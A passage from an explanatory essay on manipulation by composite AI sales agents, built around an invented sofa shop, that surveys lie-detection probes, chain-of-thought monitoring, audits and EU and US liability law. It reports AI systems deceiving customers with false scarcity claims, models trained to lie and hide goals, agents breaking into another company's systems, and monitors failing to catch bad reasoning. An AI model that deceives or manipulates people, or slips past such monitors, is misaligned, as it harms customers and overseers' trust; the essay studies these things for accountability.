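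Gemini had a goal hidden from the participants, such as persuading them to support a policy. In one condition, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. In another, it was given the goal but not the tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of the tactics in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

The text does not show where a tactic came from. "Only two left" reads the same whether a planner called for the false claim, a selector favoured it or a clerk mistyped the stock figure. The text also may not show whether its author was lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two specially trained models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other.

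### Inside the language module

Researchers try to detect such lies with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and raises an alarm if the sum is high enough.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six language models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Probes on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Accuracy reached 70–80% on models with 7 billion or more parameters, and more than 90% on a version trained for reasoning. The set-up resembles a composite system because someone else chose the position and the model only supplied the words. Boxo and colleagues doubt that it captures true deception,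 partly because their prompts told the models what to argue.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a stronger result the same year. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a linear probe they trained on pairs of texts produced under honest and deceptive instructions. The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the alarm threshold using individual word fragments instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

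Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. One kind of model treats the user as a woman, for example by using feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type had a median score of 0.85 on models prompted to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. A probe trained on the models' answers to the question "did you lie?" lost less accuracy, scoring 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

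Hollinsworth and colleagues may have overcome much of this weakness with larger probes and 163,016 training transcripts. On models with hidden goals, their probes distinguished a model's true goal from other goals with a score of up to 99.7%. This score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, so chance is 50%. But these probes detect statements that the model believes to be false, and the researchers say they do not aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are misleading but true.

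### When no alarm is the correct result

In the sofa example, the planner has the stock figures but falsely tells the language module that only two sofas are left. On Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, a model believes a statement if its context contains clear evidence for it, so the module believes that two are left. Even a perfect probe on the module would therefore raise no alarm when the module tells the customer this. The probe would be right about the module, but the planner's deception would go undetected because the planner has no probe.

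The probe would also be right to raise no alarm if every statement were true. A planner might assign the goal "mention that three people bought this sofa today" whenever a customer seems nervous, because such customers then assume that stock is running out. If three people did buy it, the language module is stating something true. The selector can create the same false impression with sincere drafts. One draft might mention that the manufacturer is discontinuing the fabric, but not that there are four hundred sofas in the warehouse. If the selector sends that draft to nervous customers because it makes them hurry, a probe on the language module will find eight honest drafts.

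Even where the module does lie, the selector can undo much of a probe's work. Suppose the module knows the stock figures, a tenth of its drafts still contain the false claim, and the shop blocks every draft that the probe flags. If the probe catches 73% of the false drafts, 2.7% of all drafts are false and get through. The chance that at least one of eight drafts is of this kind is $1 - 0.973^8$, or about 20%, and the selector then sends it. With 20 drafts the figure is 42%. The probe does reduce the share of customers who receive the false claim, from 57% to 20% with eight drafts, but by less than its detection rate suggests, because the selector looks for the very drafts that the probe missed. (This assumes that the probe misses drafts at random. If it always missed the same wording, the result would depend on how often the module used that wording.)

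### Why the labels are in dispute

To train or test a detector of deceptive intent, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough such examples, because the labels depend on what the model believes and wants. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

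It can be hard to tell manipulative intent from a learned habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may have a view of what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned habit. The same doubt applies to the sofa shop's selector. A thousand examples of it choosing "only two left" would not settle whether to label any of them as intent or habit.

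Prompts add another difficulty because a model may treat them as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, it wrote the lie with stage directions about its posture and gaze. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it maintained this claim so firmly that they think the prompt had changed its belief. A module told that it works in a shop with two sofas left might likewise be lying, playing a part or sincerely mistaken.

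Smith and colleagues, who adopt Dennett's view of belief, point out that we can usually infer an agent's beliefs from its actions if we know what it wants. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. A composite system makes this somewhat easier, because we can read its assigned goal and engineers know what they rewarded the planner for. It may also act in ways that contradict its words. If a shop claims to have two sofas and then accepts an order for twelve, accepting the order is better evidence of what it believes about its stock than anything it could write.

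### Records of assigned goals

A record of assigned goals can show whether the planner specified the misleading effect, as in "make her think stock is short", or only a sale. If it specified only a sale, an auditor has to examine the steps that follow the planner's. For Cicero, such a record could distinguish a promise the system later abandoned from one that contradicted its plan from the start.

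A monitor that reads only the instructions given to a language model can miss manipulation in its replies. In Akbulut and colleagues' second condition, the instructions gave Gemini a goal, which made it a one-sided adviser, but prohibited deception. Even so, 8.8% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic.

Goals can also be innocuous individually. In one chat, the planner might assign "ask when she is moving house", "mention that delivery slots fill up", "say that grey is popular" and "offer to hold one for an hour". A good salesman might do any of these to be helpful. Together they pressure the customer, even though none of them mentions pressure and the planner may have chosen each one separately.

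An auditor can look for such patterns by comparing many chats. Suppose the planner assigns "offer to hold one for an hour" to 60% of nervous customers and 5% of calm ones. The difference shows that the planner responds to nervousness or to something correlated with it. But nervous customers may simply like reservations, and the auditor can't rule this out from the log.

### The planner's scores for what it rejected

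The planner's scores show which other moves it could have made and how much worse it predicted they would do. If "offer to hold one for an hour" scored 0.62 and "explain the delivery terms" scored 0.40, the planner had a harmless option and rejected it because of lower predicted sales. With scores of 0.62 and 0.61, the choice reveals much less about what the planner was optimizing for.

A monitor cannot tell from a learned score, however, why an action works. The planner has reduced thousands of past chats to one number, and the reservation may have sold sofas because it frightened people or because it saved them a second visit. A planner that simulates conversations leaves better evidence. If most of the simulated customers reply that they had better buy before the sofas are gone, the planner has predicted both that customers will fear missing out and that they will buy.

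A planner could regularly mislead nervous customers without containing any representation of misleading them. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for the piece behind it. The program need not represent discovered attacks, because its search may simply find each time that this move is best. Someone checking the planner for manipulation would then have to rely on the pattern in its choices rather than on its internals.

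### A planner that reasons in words

Some planners are language models that write out their reasoning before they choose a goal. If that reasoning includes a plan to make the customer believe something false, Smith and colleagues would regard the deception label as generally unambiguous. They add that the most sophisticated deception known in current models still depends on written reasoning. But labels based on written reasoning would mark as honest any deception the planner didn't write down, and future models may need to write less.

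Cooney and colleagues tested lie detection on models trained to lie. A language model that read those models' reasoning outperformed all the probes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This advantage is partly an artefact, because they had trained the models on examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

Whether a model's text reflects how it reached its answer is a separate question from whether a monitor can use that text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied both. In one experiment, a model looked for security flaws in computer code, and three other language models graded its analysis. The graders could read the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. They gave the right grade in 42% of 59 cases, while grading every analysis as correct would have scored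 53%. Across three models, they recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades, so the material was usable and the errors came from the graders.

In the other experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's accuracy. These tasks did not involve selling or persuasion, and the results may not apply there. They still suggest that an auditor who has the planner's reasoning needs to test whether the monitor reads it competently. Li and colleagues also warn that a provider's summary of the reasoning can leave out the original's hesitation and self-correction.

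A written plan to mislead is therefore strong evidence of manipulative intent in a planner, particularly if the plan matches its assigned goal, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the planner has no such intent.

### Discarded drafts

The discarded drafts show what else the selector could have sent. If all eight drafts contain the false claim that two sofas are left, the selector had no honest draft to choose, and the auditor should look at the language module and its instructions. If seven were honest, the selector chose the one false draft over them.

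An auditor can separate the two components' contributions by comparing the rate of false claims in the drafts with the rate in the sent messages. In the sofa shop these rates are 10% and 57%. She would need very few chats to notice the difference, because in twenty chats random selection would send about two false messages, while the shop sends about eleven. She wouldn't need to see the selector's scores or know how it works, but she can't make the comparison if the company keeps only the sent messages.

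It doesn't show why the selector chose the false drafts. They may be livelier or shorter than the honest ones, or contain more factual claims, which seems to be why Hackenburg and colleagues' selector picked the drafts it did.

### Effects on people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds or chose between two invented food supplements. They then talked to Gemini or read one-sided information cards, and answered again. The researchers also tested whether participants would act when asked, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

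Talking to Gemini often changed more minds than the cards did, but using more manipulative tactics often made no significant difference. On public policy, people were about as likely to change their views when Gemini was given only the goal as when it was also told to manipulate them. In the investment task, the instructions to manipulate strengthened existing views more but did not reverse significantly more of them. In the supplement task, they reversed more. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change toward Gemini's goal, while disparaging other people was associated with more.

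These effects are evidence of influence, but the influence may not be manipulative, since a sound argument can also change a mind. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A measure of effects would also miss an attempt at manipulation that fails, for example because a customer checks the stock on her phone.

A company could measure the effect of its own false claim by sending half its customers a randomly chosen honest draft instead, then asking everyone how many sofas they thought were left. A difference between the two groups' answers would show that the claim changes beliefs, and a difference in sales would show that the change is worth money. The experiment would not show which component, if any, was relying on this effect.

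### Running the behavioural test on a deployed system

To find out what a component relies on, an auditor has to intervene, as in the behavioural test. If the system is already deployed, she can use a copy of its components and saved chats, so that no customer receives a test message.

Suppose the selector reads the customer's last message as well as the drafts. The auditor takes 1,000 past chats, each with its assigned goal and eight drafts. In about 570 of them, at least one draft contains the false claim, and in nearly all of these at least one other draft is honest. She reruns the selector on these chats and confirms that it picks a false draft every time. Next she adds a remark from the customer that she has heard the sofas are nearly gone. The drafts and the assigned goal stay the same, so any change comes from the selector. If it favoured the false claim only to produce this belief,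 that reason no longer applies. If it then picks at random, the share of false messages in these chats falls from 100% to about 18%.

As a control, the auditor runs the chats a third time with a question about stock that doesn't imply it is low. If the selector goes back to choosing the false drafts, the belief rather than the topic made the difference. She should also vary the wording of both remarks, since a selector might have learned to react to one phrase.

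Other components need different interventions.

| What the auditor tests | Outcome held fixed | What she compares | Access she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The sale, by entering a signed contract in the chat record | Assigned goals with and without the contract | The planner's inputs and outputs, and permission to rerun it |
| Language module | The belief that stock is short, by stating it in the chat | Share of drafts with the false claim, for the same assigned goal | The full instructions, every draft, and permission to rerun the module |
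| Selector that reads the chat | The same belief, by adding a customer's remark | Messages picked from identical drafts | Stored drafts, the selector's inputs, and permission to rerun it |
| Selector that reads only the drafts | The same belief, by collecting new chats in which customers already hold it | Messages picked before and after retraining | Training data, the training procedure and computing power |
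| Whole shop | The same belief, by posing as a customer who holds it | Messages sent to different test customers | A customer account |

The last test is the easiest to run and requires no cooperation from the company. It can show that the shop adapts its claims to what customers believe, but not which component adapts them. The other tests require the auditor to run the components separately, which ordinary access to a chatbot doesn't allow.

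*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines how much access auditors need for other tasks. The study varied how far an auditor could see into a model, how many queries she could make and how large a probe she could train. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer (an internal stage of the computation) was crucial, but access to further layers was not. For kinds of lie absent from the probe's training data, a larger probe helped, but more access did not always help. Goyal and colleagues did not test a composite system, but they say their method could be extended to logs. Logs matter more here than additional layers of the language module would.

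An auditor also has to know that the records are genuine. Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and found that access to the model's internals was decisive for catching them. The study covered only small classifiers. With a sales agent, an auditor could rerun a sample of logged inputs and check whether the planner assigns the same goals and the selector picks the same drafts. If the components choose partly at random, the auditor would also need the random numbers they used, or would have to repeat the runs enough times to compare frequencies.

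Companies may not give auditors this much access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Under those conditions, an auditor of the sofa shop could read the logs but could not add the customer's remark and run the selector again.

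## Who answers for manipulation that no person planned?

Suppose the furniture company bought its sales agent as separate parts. One firm supplied the language model, another supplied the planner, and an integrator joined them, added a selector and trained it on the company's past chats. When a customer complains about the two sofas, the first supplier can truthfully reply that its language model only puts other people's goals into words. The second can reply, also truthfully, that its planner only maximises a score and never handles a sentence.

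Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, counts deniability as one of three components of manipulation, along with an intention and an incentive to change somebody's decision. He allows the incentive to come from a different person, system or process. An ordinary swindler has to invent his excuses, but in the sofa shop the deniability comes from how the work is divided, although nobody divided it to create an excuse.

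These replies show at most that a component lacked intent. A brake has no intentions either, but no court would accept that as a defence from its manufacturer. There are three separate questions: whether something in the machine intended to mislead the customer, whether any person is to blame, and who must compensate her. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's mistake without being to blame for it. Similarly, a selector could meet every test of intention even though the engineers who trained it were only careless.

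### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for the harm they do. On their view, people can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. Programmers who write fixed rules usually meet this condition. The engineers here seem not to, because nobody wrote a rule telling the selector to favour talk of scarcity, and nobody could have found such a rule by reading its code before training. The selector cannot be responsible either, because it cannot understand blame or change its behaviour in response.

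Another version of the argument concerns punishment. People who suffer a serious wrong often want the wrongdoer to suffer for it. Compensation does not satisfy that wish, since an insurer can pay it. If no human deserves punishment, either the wish goes unmet or courts punish someone who merely happened to be involved.

Krook's main example of this problem is a Belgian man who allegedly took his own life after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Academics wrote in an open letter that a person who had behaved like the chatbot would have been guilty of incitement to suicide and of failing to help a person in need. Krook adds that criminal intent may be hard or even impossible to prove in an AI system.

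In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan identifies a more practical gap. The law has granted legal personality to non-human entities for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but all of them have acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable person in that position. Rajagopalan concludes that making AI systems legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement. A court can locate the furniture company, but someone who runs a sales agent from a rented server under a false name may be fully to blame and still out of reach.

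### Fault without a plan

The engineers did not plan the false claim, but somebody decided to score the selector on sales alone. A person could see the danger in this without predicting the sentence "only two left", because a score with no term for truth ranks a false sentence that sells above a true one that doesn't. "It only maximises a score" therefore describes a choice that a person made, and it is reasonable to require that person to defend it.

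The integrator also chose to connect the planner to the language model. A language model that invents a shortage in one draft out of ten might be tolerable if a salesman read each draft before sending it. Writing eight drafts and sending the one expected to sell best raises the share of misled customers to 57%. The integrator, rather than either supplier, set up that process and could have calculated its effect before the shop opened. There seems to be a gap in responsibility only because the argument considers the suppliers separately and leaves out the integrator.

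Even engineers who overlooked all this could have read some of the messages and compared them with the stock records. Ignorance excuses people who made a reasonable effort to find out, but it is a poor excuse for people who profit from not knowing. Holding a company responsible only for what it knows also gives it a good reason not to read its own chats.

Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that the people involved were only careless, while the customer suffered what would have been deliberate deception if a salesman had done it. This reply is fair, and it also leaves room for harms that even careful testing would have missed. But the remaining gap is much smaller than the original argument claimed. It is the difference between the blame people deserve and the blame the act would deserve if a person had done it, and it need not stop anyone from compensating the customer.

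### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

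The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added the reference to effects during drafting so that the ban would not cover only systems meant to change behaviour. The word "purposefully" still seems to require a purpose, but the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* weaken that requirement considerably. The Commission applies the word to techniques that are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, and also to techniques that "objectively aim" to do so. On its reading, the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. For example, a system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or it may have learned to deceive because deception improved its performance, which is how the sofa shop's selector came to favour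 the false claim.

The Commission accepts in its guidelines that the objective may be the system's own, so an authority doesn't have to decide whether the planner, the selector or the whole shop had it. But the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), described the guidelines as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. The Court could read "purposefully" more strictly. It could also apply the word to deceptive techniques, which the grammar of the article allows.

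The European Commission also brings back something like intent through an exception. It does not count manipulative behaviour as purposeful if the behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It makes a similar allowance for systems that sometimes invent facts. An authority would need something like the behavioural test to tell whether a behaviour is incidental. By that test, the language module's false drafts look incidental, but the selector's preference for them does not. Franklin and colleagues had recommended much the same approach for the draft Act, using Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent.

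The Commission gives particular weight to whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the significant harm and whether they took steps to avoid it. So although the ban does not require intent, in practice it is close to a test of reasonable care.

The sofa shop would probably escape the ban because the harm to each customer is too small. In the invented figures used so far, 57% of customers receive the false claim and 30% of those buy only because of it, which is about 1,700 sales in 10,000 chats. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also wants the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Buying a sofa in a hurry rarely has such an effect, though buying one on credit without being able to afford it might.

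Ordinary consumer law fits the shop better, and it still applies alongside the AI Act. The Commission notes that under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The directive could therefore cover a planner that brings up three genuine sales whenever a customer seems nervous.

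Critics also think the ban covers too little. Krook doubts that it can prevent harm that builds up over weeks of seemingly insignificant conversations. The article as adopted mentions only behaviour. Franklin and colleagues had wanted it to protect people's preferences too, because a preference that a system distorts today may not affect behaviour until much later.

### The defence that California removed

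California's Assembly Bill 316 bars civil defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone, and took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, explained her reasons, referring to cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm.

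The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence that their system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law also creates no new duty of care. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) discusses the law alongside an older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

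In a lawsuit over the sofas, the furniture company could not argue that the selector taught itself to mislead customers. It could argue that the integrator should have tested the selector, and the integrator could answer that the company never supplied stock figures. Both arguments concern what people did, which is presumably what the legislators wanted.

But the defence of unforeseeability could revive the old excuse that "the system did it autonomously", because "nobody could have foreseen what the system would learn" is a very similar claim. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and personal injury, anticipates that developers might call a harm unforeseeable because the specific causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure. It argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility.

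The result depends on how precisely a court describes what the defendant had to foresee. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that this selector would learn to tell nervous customers about two sofas, but it was much easier to predict that a selector trained on sales would favour false claims if they increased sales. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that choosing replies for their persuasive effect could lower accuracy, and the Commission warned the same year that systems may learn to deceive because deception improves their performance. An integrator who trains such a selector in 2026 would struggle to argue that the false claims were unforeseeable.

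### Makers of components

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the European Union's rules on defective products, under which an injured person does not have to prove fault. Software now counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. It also cannot make a defective product safe by attaching a warning.

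No court has yet had a chance to apply these rules to a new product. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. (The original text was off by one day, and the European Union corrected it in May 2026.) Less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other states had prepared drafts.

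The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the whole product. In a composite system, it may be hard to tell which component is defective. The language model may invent facts no more often than its supplier stated, and the selector may predict sales accurately. The defect then exists only in the combination, which protects the suppliers but not the integrator, because the integrator manufactured the combination.

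The European Union also treats a component as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates it or consents to someone else integrating it. Developers who release a language model as free, open-source software outside any business are not liable for its defects, but whoever builds it into a commercial product can be. The AI Act is stricter, since a free licence does not exempt a system from the ban on manipulation.

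None of this helps the customer with the sofa, because a purely financial loss does not trigger liability under the Directive. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A system like the one Zhang and colleagues built for wildfires could cause such harm. Suppose a European emergency service used one, and the language model promised a resident a van that nobody had arranged. If he waited at home and was burned, he could have a claim. He would have to show that the system was defective and caused his injury, although a court can presume either if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. He would not have to show that any component meant to mislead him.

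The developer could reply that the promise was only information, which the Directive does not count as a product. The Directive's examples of such information are media files, e-books and source code. A sentence that a system composes to get one frightened resident to act seems closer to the software's behaviour than to an e-book, but the courts will have to decide.

### Risky agents without intentions

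Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give a general rationale for measures of this sort. AI programs, at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that people do, so if liability depends on intention, anyone can avoid it by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin therefore compare AI programs to agents acting on behalf of a principal. The law already holds employers liable for much of what their employees do, and for failing to train and supervise them.

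Ayres and Balkin recommend two established legal techniques. A court can ascribe intent to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the court can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of the actual state of mind. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human being, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

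This makes the law stricter about programs than about people, which they justify by the purpose of the gentler rules. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that requirement, people would be afraid to join in public debate. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for requiring states to prove a subjective state of mind when they prosecute online threats. That reason does not apply to programs, which have no political liberty and do not censor themselves out of fear.

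Companies that run AI systems could make them refuse lawful requests as a precaution. Ayres and Balkin have a partial answer. They accept that listeners have a right to receive information, but point out that courts do not protect a malicious speaker merely because an audience wanted to hear him.

Their proposal depends less on machines lacking intentions than its title suggests. The sofa shop's selector intended the sale by the behavioural test, but it has no liberty that a more lenient standard would protect. The argument therefore applies equally to a risky agent with intentions.

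Ascribing intentions is the weaker of the two techniques because it presumes that a program intends everything it foreseeably causes, which removes the difference between an aim and a side effect. The sofa shop's program would then intend the shop's bad reviews as much as its sales. That may not matter when a court only has to decide who pays, but the court could not use the presumption to judge how serious the conduct was.

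### What the law loses without intent

Suppose one furniture company sets its planner's assigned goal to "make her think stock is short". Another learns from an auditor that its selector favours false claims and leaves it running because sales are good. A third never checks whether its selector favours false claims. All three have acted unreasonably, but they do not deserve the same penalty.

Courts can keep most of this grading if they look at the people behind the system. Ayres and Balkin say that someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure should count as acting with actual malice. By the same reasoning, the company that assigns the deceptive goal has direct intent, and the one that ignores its auditor is at least reckless. The Commission treats knowledge similarly under the related ban on exploiting vulnerable people. Bias from training data is not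 automatically exploitation, but it can become so if the provider knows about the unlawful discrimination and the likely harm and does not correct the bias.

The main drawback of an objective standard arises when a company never checked its system. The standard treats the company's selector, which picks false claims because they sell, much like a language model that makes random mistakes equally often. The selector is more dangerous, because it will favour another false claim if someone blocks the first. A court could treat this as evidence of risk without calling it wickedness.

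Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would go further. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, and cite experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals and developed their own strategies. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the proposal, the law could assign intent and responsibility for a system's conduct to developers, integrators, deployers or users without treating the system as a legal person. This would preserve more of the existing grades of fault than Ayres and Balkin's approach, but it would also bring back the disputes about where a component ends and which component had the aim.

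Damages meant to punish are harder to preserve, because they usually require more than carelessness. In American copyright law, wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin accept that a language model cannot infringe wilfully, so a court could make such an award only if a person had done so. Without that award, manipulation can be profitable. Suppose each of the 1,700 extra sofas earns €100, and 2% of the buyers claim €500 each. The company makes €170,000 and pays out €17,000. A fine based on turnover, or an order to hand over the profits, would remove the incentive without requiring proof of intent.

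Offences that require a purpose are the most difficult. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law as an area where liability depends on a state of mind, but they apply their proposal only to defamation and copyright. Their argument about liberty would count against extending it to prison sentences. Unlike a program, an engineer on trial has freedom to lose, and the Supreme Court's reasons in *Counterman* protect her as much as anyone else. Objective standards are better suited to damages, fines and orders to change a system. In a case like the one Krook describes, the family may find that no one is guilty of the crime a human adviser would have committed, but it would be worse to convict someone of an intention she never had.

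Objective standards remove the advantage of dividing a system into parts or not checking what it does. They can also reward precautions. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour for companies that take reasonable steps, such as filtering their models' output and keeping the filters up to date. They also cite a 2023 US Senate bill that would have made companies strictly liable for certain breaches of securities law involving AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A similar rule for sales agents could require the seller to test the assembled system and keep its discarded drafts.

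### Who should have done what

Meta built Cicero's planner, language module and filters, combined them and entered the system in the league, so it could not have blamed a supplier. The sofa shop, by contrast, involves four firms. Ayres and Balkin would base each firm's duty on its role, as with firms that jointly make a consumer product. The European Commission expects each operator to take the measures it is best placed to take.

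| Firm | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the language model | How often the model invents facts in sales messages | Reduce and publish that rate; train the model to refuse instructions to deceive; forbid deceptive uses in its terms |
| Supplier of the planner | That the reward counts sales and nothing else | Offer a reward that subtracts complaints and returns; record assigned goals; warn buyers that nothing in the score discourages deception |
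| Integrator | That picking the best of eight drafts multiplies false claims, and that no component receives stock figures | Check facts before the selector sees the drafts; write fewer drafts; test the assembled system |
| Deployer (the furniture company) | The real stock, and what customers complain about | Connect the stock records; read samples of chats; switch the system off; write to customers it has misled |

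These measures differ greatly in effect. If the supplier of the language model halved the share of false drafts to 5%, 34% of customers would still receive the false claim. To bring that share of customers below 1%, the supplier would have to limit false drafts to about one in 800. The integrator could reduce the share of customers to 19% by generating two drafts instead of eight, or to 10% by choosing among the eight at random. The furniture company could stop almost all of these claims by checking every statement about stock against its own records.

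The supplier of the language model has the best excuse of the four, since it doesn't know how many sofas any seller has in stock. The excuse is weaker if the supplier advertises the model for sales work, and it fails if the model readily follows an instruction to deceive. The Commission expects suppliers of general-purpose systems to build in feasible safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation. The planner's supplier is in a similar position if its customers choose the score, but not if it delivers the planner with sales as the default reward, because then it has chosen the score itself.

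It is less clear what the furniture company owes, because parts of Ayres and Balkin's proposal suggest different answers. They say that nobody should be able to reduce a duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. But when a language model accuses someone of crimes it made up, they compare it to a badly designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. Suppose good design reduces the rate of false claims to 1%. In 10,000 chats, 100 customers would still hear the false claim that only two sofas are left. An employer would normally be liable if a salesman carelessly told them this, but the maker of a reasonably designed product might owe them nothing.

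Both standards can apply if each covers different firms. The furniture company speaks to customers in its own name and keeps the money, so it should answer for each false claim as if a salesman had made it. The integrator and the two suppliers should answer for unreasonable design. Contracts can let the furniture company recover some of its losses from them, which gives it a reason to ask for test results before it buys.

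Shared duties can still go undone if each firm assumes another has run the tests. The integrator is the natural choice to test the assembled system because it can run the components both separately and together. The furniture company could also name one employee who must read the results and has the power to switch the system off. A court could then question that person and, if necessary, have them replaced. Rajagopalan finds that some AI agents have no such officeholder behind them.
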